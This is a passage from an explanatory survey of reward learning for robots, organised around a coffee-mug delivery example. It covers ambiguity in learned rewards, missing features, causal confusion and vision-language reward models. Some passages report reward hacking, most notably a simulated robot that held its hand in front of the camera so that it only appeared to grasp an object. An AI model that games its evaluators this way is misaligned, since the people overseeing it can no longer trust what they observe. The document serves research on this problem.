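Demonstrations can be ambiguous too. *Robots That Know What to Ask* points out that if the distance from the laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the robot cannot tell whether the user did not care about that distance or just was not paying attention.

### When the ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows what each kind of feedback would leave undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited data from a person who follows the user model exactly. Error-free comparisons, for example, leave the reward's scale undetermined. The scale doesn't affect which motion is best, but it matters if a designer adds the learned reward to a term of fixed size, such as a bonus for success.

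Comparisons of whole deliveries from the same starting point also cannot show whether a reward includes shaping terms, the potential-based bonuses described earlier. If the potential is zero once the task ends, these bonuses add the same amount to every return. Someone inspecting a learned reward with a bonus for approaching the user might therefore wrongly conclude that the user likes having the arm nearby.

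Skalse and colleagues show that, in a fixed environment, the ambiguity left by most kinds of feedback does not affect which policy is best. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the user prefers a fast delivery to a slow one, and a slow one to a spill. Returns of 1, 0.8 and 0 fit this order, and so do 1, 0.2 and 0. If the straight path is fast but spills the coffee 30 percent of the time, its expected return is 0.7 in both cases. The slow but reliable detour returns 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so it is the better choice only in the first. A noisy-rational user would reveal more over many answers, because how often they make mistakes depends on the size of the gaps between returns.

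The ambiguity can also become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose that passing over the laptop spills coffee 10 percent of the time, and that demonstrations show an average penalty of 1 per pass. Each spill might carry a penalty of 10 and a clean pass none, or every pass might carry a penalty of 1 whether or not it spills. With a fuller mug that spills half of the time, the average penalty would be 5 in the first case and still 1 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on an action's outcome, as they do here, demonstrations may place no limit on the action's average reward wherever the outcome probabilities change. Comparing a pass that spills with one that doesn't would resolve the ambiguity in this example.

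Varied feedback seems to help. Baur and colleagues learned rewards in simulation, kept them fixed, and retrained policies under changed conditions. In two grid worlds, they made the results of actions less predictable. Policies trained on rewards from all four types of feedback lost less performance than those trained on rewards from a single type. However, the combined rewards were also learned from more feedback in total.

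### When no weights explain the feedback

The robot has a different problem if it lacks a feature the user cares about. Suppose its reward uses only speed and clearance, but the user wants the mug to stay close to the table. The robot shows ten pairs in which one motion is faster and further from the laptop. In five of the pairs, the user rejects that motion because it lifts the mug too high. With any positive weights on speed and clearance, the robot must treat those five answers as mistakes.

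*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) detects this by estimating β together with the weights. The estimated β is high if some weights explain the feedback well, and low for all weights if none do. In the example, the probability of the ten answers is about 1 in 1,000 at β = 0. They are 165 times less probable if the user is assumed to pick the faster, safer motion 90 percent of the time. The robot should therefore conclude that it doesn't understand the answers, and it should hardly change its weights.

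A low β could also mean that the user is distracted, so the robot needs further evidence before it concludes that a feature is missing. The robot can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with many features can often find weights that roughly explain a correction, and treat the rest of the correction as noise. It may then need much more feedback before it notices that no single set of weights explains all the corrections.

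Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, describe how a person can teach the missing feature:

1. The person corrects the robot, and the estimated β falls below a threshold.
2. The person gives several feature traces, which are short movements from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. To teach "near the laptop", they start with the arm above the laptop and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance.
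3. A neural network learns a feature between 0 and 1 that decreases along each trace.
4. The robot adds the feature with a weight of zero, then uses the original correction to update that weight.

Traces provide a lot of training data because each state in a trace should score higher than every state after it. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the researchers' tests, yields 741 pairs.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds used a simulator to teach three features with ten traces each. Their features were not significantly less accurate than the researchers' own. The researchers then set the weights using their own corrections, and the resulting rewards were more accurate than those that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning produced from an expert's demonstrations on a real arm.

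The study specified which features people should teach, so it did not test whether they could identify what was missing. A user who wants the robot to feel "comfortable" to be around may not know where to start a trace. A feature the robot already has can also fail in a new scene, for example if the robot has only seen the laptop in one place. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this case from a missing feature. For a feature that fails this way, the robot expands the training data artificially instead of asking the person to teach the feature again.

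### Right answers for the wrong reason

A neural-network reward model that learns its own features can learn the wrong ones. It may rely on something that accompanied good behaviour in the training data but didn't make it good. Researchers call this causal confusion.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in simulation in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They recorded 324 motions by mixing a skilled policy with different amounts of random action, then labelled all 52,326 possible pairs using the true reward, so the answers contained no errors. They trained a reward model on these pairs, tested it on 1,770 pairs of new motions and trained a policy on the learned reward.

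| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The failing policies scored higher under the learned rewards than the successful ones did, so poor reinforcement learning does not explain these failures. In the feeding task, the failing policy averaged a learned return of 277, compared with 124 for the successful one.

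In the feeding recordings, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face. The model learned that moving the spoon further in that direction was good, instead of learning that the spoon should be close to the mouth. The policy therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. If every recorded delivery approached the user from the left, the mug robot might likewise learn that further right is always better and carry the coffee past them.

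In the reaching task, high speed happened to accompany high reward slightly more often than not. The policy folded the arm and spun it very fast, at speeds the training data did not cover.

More data helped only in some tasks. As the number of pairs rose from 780 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 6 to 60 percent, but success at scratching stayed near zero. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved reaching but did not help feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the model needed. Scratching improved sharply once the researchers added an input showing whether the robot had scratched correctly. This supports teaching important features separately, though doing so requires someone to know what those features are.

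Hiding a relevant input also hurt performance. When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when the model could observe everything relevant.

Collecting fresh feedback on the trained policy's behavior, as Christiano and colleagues did, does not always solve this problem. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues repeatedly added comparisons involving ten motions from the latest policy, then updated both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model still predicted the answers well, but the policy still performed poorly. Fresh feedback can expose a mistake, but the model may correct it by relying on another misleading pattern.

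Even with a correct reward, a policy may learn the wrong goal if the training scenes are too similar. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes agents trained on the game CoinRun with the coin always on the right. These agents could confuse getting the coin with running to the right. The remedy is to vary the scenes both while the robot collects feedback and while the policy learns.

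### What the person judging cannot see

A reward model can correctly predict people's answers and still miss their intent when people cannot see what is wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives an example from the system that Christiano and colleagues built. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The people judging the videos approved, and the robot learned to produce that appearance.

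DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, about the same system, argues that regular feedback lets people spot and correct undesired behaviour, but they can do this only if the behaviour is visible. People judging more clips from the same camera would have rewarded the false grasp again. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to help people judge depth.

A robot acting at random would rarely hold its hand where it misleads people watching through the camera. Reinforcement learning makes such accidents common because it reinforces whatever behavior people approve of. An overhead video of the mug might not show coffee dripping from the underside. A second camera or a look at the table afterwards would reveal the drips, but someone would first have to suspect that the video missed something.

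### Checking a learned reward

Accuracy on new comparisons is a weak check if those comparisons resemble the training data. Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between learned and true rewards using EPIC, a method that ignores differences in scale and shaping. In the feeding task, they compared a reward learned from error-free answers with one learned from noisy answers. The noisy version was closer to the true reward on the training motions (0.136 against 0.165) but further from it on the motions of the trained policies (0.164 against 0.130). A check that leaves out the behaviour a reward produces can therefore rank the wrong reward higher.

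EPIC also requires the true reward, which nobody has for a real user. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which needs only a person's comparisons:

coefficient = (agreements − disagreements) / √((agreements + disagreements + ties only in the reward) × (agreements + disagreements + ties only in the person's answers))

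The coefficient runs from −1, when the learned reward reverses every one of the user's choices, to 1, when it matches them all. If the reward agrees with eight of ten choices and disagrees with two, the coefficient is 0.6. Rescaling the reward doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does shaping if the motions start in the same place.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people set rewards by hand. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners adjusted the weights of eight reward features for Lunar Lander to match an expert's choices on 15 pairs of videos. All saw the returns of both motions in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time in the group that saw the coefficient and 20 percent of the time in the other group.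 The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small and results varied widely within them. The researchers also assumed that the eight features were sufficient.

They then used a smooth version of the coefficient to train reward models directly. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, these models captured different driving styles better than models trained with the usual loss for comparisons. But the ambiguity remains, because in the limit where the smooth version matches the original coefficient, every reward that agrees with all the answers is equally good. With the laptop and the person side by side, those rewards include all three in the mug table.

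The coefficient is also only as informative as the motions people compare. Without ties, the feeding reward's 97.6 percent accuracy corresponds to a coefficient of 0.95, yet its policy failed 40 percent of the time. Muslimani and colleagues drew their Lunar Lander videos from agents trained on different reward functions, which gives a wider range of behaviour. A robot's designers should also include motions from the policy they intend to use. But recordings of bad behaviour are often scarce, especially on real robots.

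Another option is to show users what the robot has learned. In the feature-teaching study, Bobu and colleagues showed participants 3D pictures of the features they had taught. Participants generally thought the robot had learned the right feature, and seeing the pictures tended to strengthen their belief that they had taught it well. Most of the features were good, so the study does not show whether people would notice a bad one. For the mug, it may be more useful to show the path the arm would take if the person sat elsewhere, because that would reveal a wrong division of weight between the laptop and the person.

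The robot can also be cautious where its candidate rewards disagree. After the person moves, the straight path's return ranges from 0.34 to 0.66 across the three users, and the detour's ranges from 0.16 to 0.72. A robot designed to avoid the worst outcome would take the straight path until it can ask. This protects the user only if the robot's uncertainty covers what matters to the user. If every candidate reward omits the mug's height, they may all agree on a motion that lifts it too high.

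Penalising unfamiliar behaviour does not guarantee a fix either. Tien and colleagues trained a network to recognise motions unlike those in the reward model's training data, then subtracted a penalty for such motions from the learned reward. The policy exploited the penalty too, and performed even worse.

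## Can general-purpose reward models stand in for the user?

A user has to answer far more questions if the robot must also learn from the answers what counts as delivering a mug. General-purpose reward models could provide that knowledge instead. Developers train these vision-language models on videos of many robots and tasks, and the models score new videos against a written instruction. If the scores captured enough of what people want, a robot would need little feedback from its own user.

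### From a video to a score

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two models to rate a robot's attempt from 1 to 5. Each model takes a video of the whole attempt and an instruction such as "place the mug in front of the user". An attempt scores 1 if nothing relevant to the goal has changed by the end, 3 if it makes good progress but misses a major requirement, 4 if it misses a single minor one, and 5 if it meets every requirement.

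Many of the training videos came from a public collection of successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues had to create failures. For some videos, they changed only the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a complete failure if the instruction is "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short and added real successes and failures from RoboArena, a project in which people run robots in many places and score the attempts. On a test set that people had checked, the smaller model's scores were off by 0.85 points on average, compared with 1.45 when its training data left out the artificial failures.

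*Robometer* learns from comparisons and progress labels instead of five-point scores. A frame's progress label is its position in a successful video, so the halfway frame gets 0.5. The model also predicts whether the task is finished, so a training run can end an attempt without a person watching.

Developers can use the scores as rewards for reinforcement learning or to select recordings for a policy to imitate. In one test, researchers used Robometer to search unlabelled recordings for the 100 clips most relevant to an instruction. Policies trained on these clips succeeded, on average, 4.5 times as often as those trained on clips chosen by the best alternative method.

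Lee and colleagues also tested whether their larger model could replace a person as the source of reward for a real robot arm. The person gave 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often the arm succeeded in 20 trials:

| Task | Before training | Rewards from a person | Rewards from RoboReward | Rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | 75% | 50% | 10% |
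| Opening a drawer | 10% | 90% | 80% | 45% |

RoboReward clearly beat Google's more general robotics model, but a yes or no from a person still worked better. In the Robometer study, the arm reached 85 percent success with Robometer's rewards but only 55 percent with RoboReward's. RoboReward often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. In a simulated microwave-opening task, *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) found that RoboReward worked better than a reward for success alone but worse than methods that gave a reward at every step.

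### Making scores and comparisons agree

A model can contradict itself by giving one video the higher score but preferring the other in a direct comparison. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in labels from GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model whose labels were used to train a new model. GPT-5 mini scored robot videos from 1 to 5 and compared pairs of videos of the same task. About 20 percent of the comparisons contradicted the scores.

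The researchers trusted the comparisons more, because these agreed better with people's judgments. They then corrected the scores with a method called POISE (Preference-Ordered Isotonic Score Editing):

1. Put the videos of a task in order from worst to best, according to the comparisons.
2. Change the scores as little as possible, in terms of squared differences, so that they never fall along this order.
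3. Round the results to whole numbers.

Suppose three mug deliveries have scores of 4, 3 and 5, and the comparisons rank them in that order, from worst to best. The first two scores contradict the ranking, so POISE replaces both with their average, 3.5, and rounds up, giving final scores of 4, 4 and 5. Wang and colleagues prove that the scores before rounding are closer to the true ones than the originals were, if the comparisons are correct. If the comparisons are biased, POISE copies the bias into the scores.

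The resulting four-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer for 83 percent of video pairs, compared with 58 percent for the RoboReward model of the same size and 82 percent for GPT-5 mini. Most of the gain over RoboReward came from adding comparisons to the training data, since a version trained on uncorrected labels also reached 82 percent. The corrections mainly improved consistency, raising the agreement between the model's scores and its comparisons from 65 to 72 percent.

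Wang and colleagues used these rewards to train a model that generates videos of robots doing tasks. Annotators preferred its videos to those from a RoboReward-trained version in about 69 percent of 68 comparisons. Wang and colleagues did not use the rewards to train a physical robot, and a convincing video of a mug arriving safely does not show that a robot could carry it there.

### FLORA: scoring outcomes, moments and rubrics

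*FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of models that NVIDIA uses to label robot recordings. The reward model has 27 billion parameters and produces three kinds of score.

The outcome score again runs from 1 to 5. To get a finer reward, the system can average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If the model gives a delivery a 60 percent chance of a 5 and a 40 percent chance of a 4, the average is 4.6, which becomes 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

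The model can also label every half second of a recording as normal, suboptimal or a failure. It uses later frames to spot earlier mistakes, so if the mug starts leaking after it hits the laptop, the model can mark the collision as the failure. Because the labels depend on later frames, they are suitable for analysing recordings but not for controlling a robot live. For the third kind of score, the user writes a rubric that divides the total credit among the steps of the task.

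The next table compares FLORA with other models, including OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra. The error is the average distance from the correct score on a five-point scale. The ranking score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how well a model orders attempts at the same task by quality. The last column gives the share of failure moments each model found in 40 recordings of two-armed robots. The figures for Robometer and RoboReward come from earlier publications that used somewhat different test procedures.

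| Model | Error | Ranking | Failure moments found |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORA | 0.40 | 0.72 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0% |
| RoboReward | 0.67 | 0.47 | Not tested |
| Robometer | 0.75 | 0.66 | Not tested |

GPT-6 Astra detected bad moments almost as well as FLORA but never labelled them as failures. FLORA labelled about 11 percent of normal moments as failures. Because normal moments were far more common, this produced about 430 false alarms, compared with 160 real failures found. Someone using FLORA to monitor a mug-carrying arm would mostly be checking false alarms. Leng and colleagues' main results measure the accuracy of the labels, not how much a policy improves by learning from them.

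### What the scores leave out

A five-point completion score gives both the straight path and the detour a 5, and progress labels, like the sketched curves described earlier, don't distinguish them either. One common test of progress models measures how closely their predictions follow elapsed time in successful videos, so a model that only output elapsed time would get a perfect score.

Some of these models consider how the robot moves, but they apply a fixed standard. Wang and colleagues instruct their model to score only the final state, but when it compares videos with similar outcomes, it can use efficiency, smoothness and side effects to decide between them. It could therefore rank the straight path above the detour for efficiency, even though the careful user prefers the detour. FLORA's definition of a suboptimal moment also includes hesitant and inefficient movement, so it could penalize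 an arm that slows down near a person. A robot trained on such scores would learn a style of movement that its user did not choose.

None of these studies tests whether a model's scores agree with the preferences of individual people. For RoboReward's test set, annotators checked whether the video and instruction justified each score, not whether they liked the motion. Wang and colleagues come closest, with human preference ratings for 1,000 test cases. Their model's scores had a correlation of 0.42 with these ratings and its comparisons had a correlation of 0.55, but both figures pool all the ratings. As with pooled answers, these figures may not reveal that a model fails completely for a minority of users.

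### The argument for collecting bad behaviour

General reward models can also miss faults that nearly everyone would object to. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that these models score attempts too generously because their training data contain too few real failures. Researchers usually collect successful demonstrations for robots to imitate and discard the rest. A model trained on this data can learn that movement towards the goal is good without learning what makes an attempt unacceptable. Swapping the instructions or shortening the videos doesn't fill this gap, because the robot is still moving competently and the model sees no failures such as an arm clipping a laptop and spilling coffee.

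Tian and colleagues compared three reward models with the scores people gave to robots in RoboArena. The models were one trained on successful videos and artificial failures, GPT-5 with a suitable prompt, and a vision-language model trained to predict progress. On picking up and placing objects, the models ordered 72 to 77 percent of pairs the way people did. On tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, agreement fell to 52 to 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a separate example, a robot had to lift a lid without touching a bowl. It knocked the bowl, but all three models kept giving it high rewards.

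The percentages show that the models rank attempts badly, but the evidence that they usually score attempts too high comes mainly from individual videos. Tool use may also be harder to judge for reasons other than a shortage of failures, such as small details that are hard to see.

A second experiment tested the proposed remedy more directly by giving GPT-5 examples of failures before asking it to score new attempts. Written descriptions of failures hardly helped. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of the failed attempt improved it by about 10 percent even on pouring and tool use. However, the examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the experiment doesn't show how much examples of failures in one task would help with scoring another.

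Failures are harder to collect from a real robot than from a language model, which can produce thousands of bad answers without harming anyone. Each attempt takes time, someone has to reset the scene, and the robot may damage itself or injure a person. Tian and colleagues therefore mainly ask laboratories and companies to keep and share the failures that already happen during testing and everyday use. They recommend supplementing these with simulated failures, but warn that simulators reproduce complex physics and rare events poorly.

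A reward model could report when it is uncertain, but without examples of failure, developers cannot easily measure how often it approves bad behaviour. Engineers could also write explicit rules, such as "the mug must never be above the laptop". Rules are easier to check and need less data, but nobody can list everything that might go wrong in a home. For known hazards, explicit rules work well alongside a reward model that reports its uncertainty.

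More failure data would help a model recognise spills and collisions, which almost everyone rejects. It would not settle whether passing over a laptop without spilling is acceptable, because a hurried user and a careful user would label the same video differently.

### Adding a few answers from the user

A combined design would use a general model to judge whether the robot is doing the task competently, and a few of the user's answers to learn their preferences. Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFT*, tested something close to this on a humanoid robot:

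1. One expert compared 100 pairs of attempts, considering success, clean grasps, smooth motion and safe contact.
2. GPT-5.5 scored the frames of each attempt 12 times, with some random variation.
3. For each attempt, the researchers kept one of the 12 sets of scores, choosing them so that the totals agreed with as many of the expert's answers as possible.
4. They trained a smaller reward model on the selected scores.
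5. The robot practised, and the reward model scored its movements. The system marked each short stretch of movement as good if its score was in the top 30 percent of those that began in similar-looking scenes.
6. The policy learned from both good and bad stretches, and the researchers then had it produce the good kind.

After two rounds of practice, success rates rose from 53 to 96 percent for passing a plate from one hand to the other, 70 to 98 percent for inserting a bottle into a carrier, and 93 to 100 percent for packing a box. The researchers collected no further demonstrations or comparisons during practice.

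These gains show that the whole process works, but Chen and colleagues do not report a version without the expert's answers, so it is unclear how much those answers contributed. The third step may also have learned little from them. With about 200 attempts in 100 pairs, each attempt appeared in roughly one pair, so its scores usually had to fit only one answer. If one attempt's 12 totals ranged from 60 to 70 and the other's from 65 to 75, the researchers could find scores to match either answer. Agreement with the expert therefore doesn't show that the scores reflected the expert's reasons. The study also measured only success, and all the answers came from one person who had been told what to value.

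For the mug, a designer could put the general model's completion score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, into the earlier formula for combining goal and style:

return = bonus × completion score + weights · features

The user's answers would then only have to determine the weights. But small errors in the completion score can outweigh the user's preference. Suppose the completion bonus is 2, and the general model scores the straight path 5 but the detour 4 because the detour looks hesitant. The bonus is multiplied by the rescaled scores, which are 1 and 0.75. For the careful user, the straight path has a return of 2 + 0.34 = 2.34 and the detour 1.5 + 0.72 = 2.22, so the robot takes the path this user dislikes.

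Counting every score of 4 or 5 as a full success would fix this example, because the detour's return would rise to 2.72. But the robot would then ignore minor requirements that the user might care about. It might also learn more slowly, since Lee and colleagues found that policies in simulation improved faster with learned progress scores than with learned judgments of success or failure. A designer could use progress scores while the robot learns to deliver the mug, then switch to a simple test of success when it chooses between styles.

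Users could also state their preferences in a rubric for FLORA, for example by giving 0.6 of the credit for a full mug and 0.4 for never passing over the laptop. In a test on 40 recordings, FLORA's rubric scores had an error of 0.065 compared with people's, and GPT-6 Astra's had 0.036. The test measured how accurately the models applied a rubric, not whether the rubric captured what its author wanted. Freeform Preference Learning, which scores named qualities separately, could also provide style scores. A robot needs some such signal because a policy can complete its tasks and still ignore the requested style, as the LIBERO-PeRM tests showed.

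None of these studies tests whether a general model plus a few answers satisfies individual users better than either alone. To find out, researchers could have both hurried and careful users teach the same robot, then ask them to choose between the resulting motions without telling them which method produced each one.
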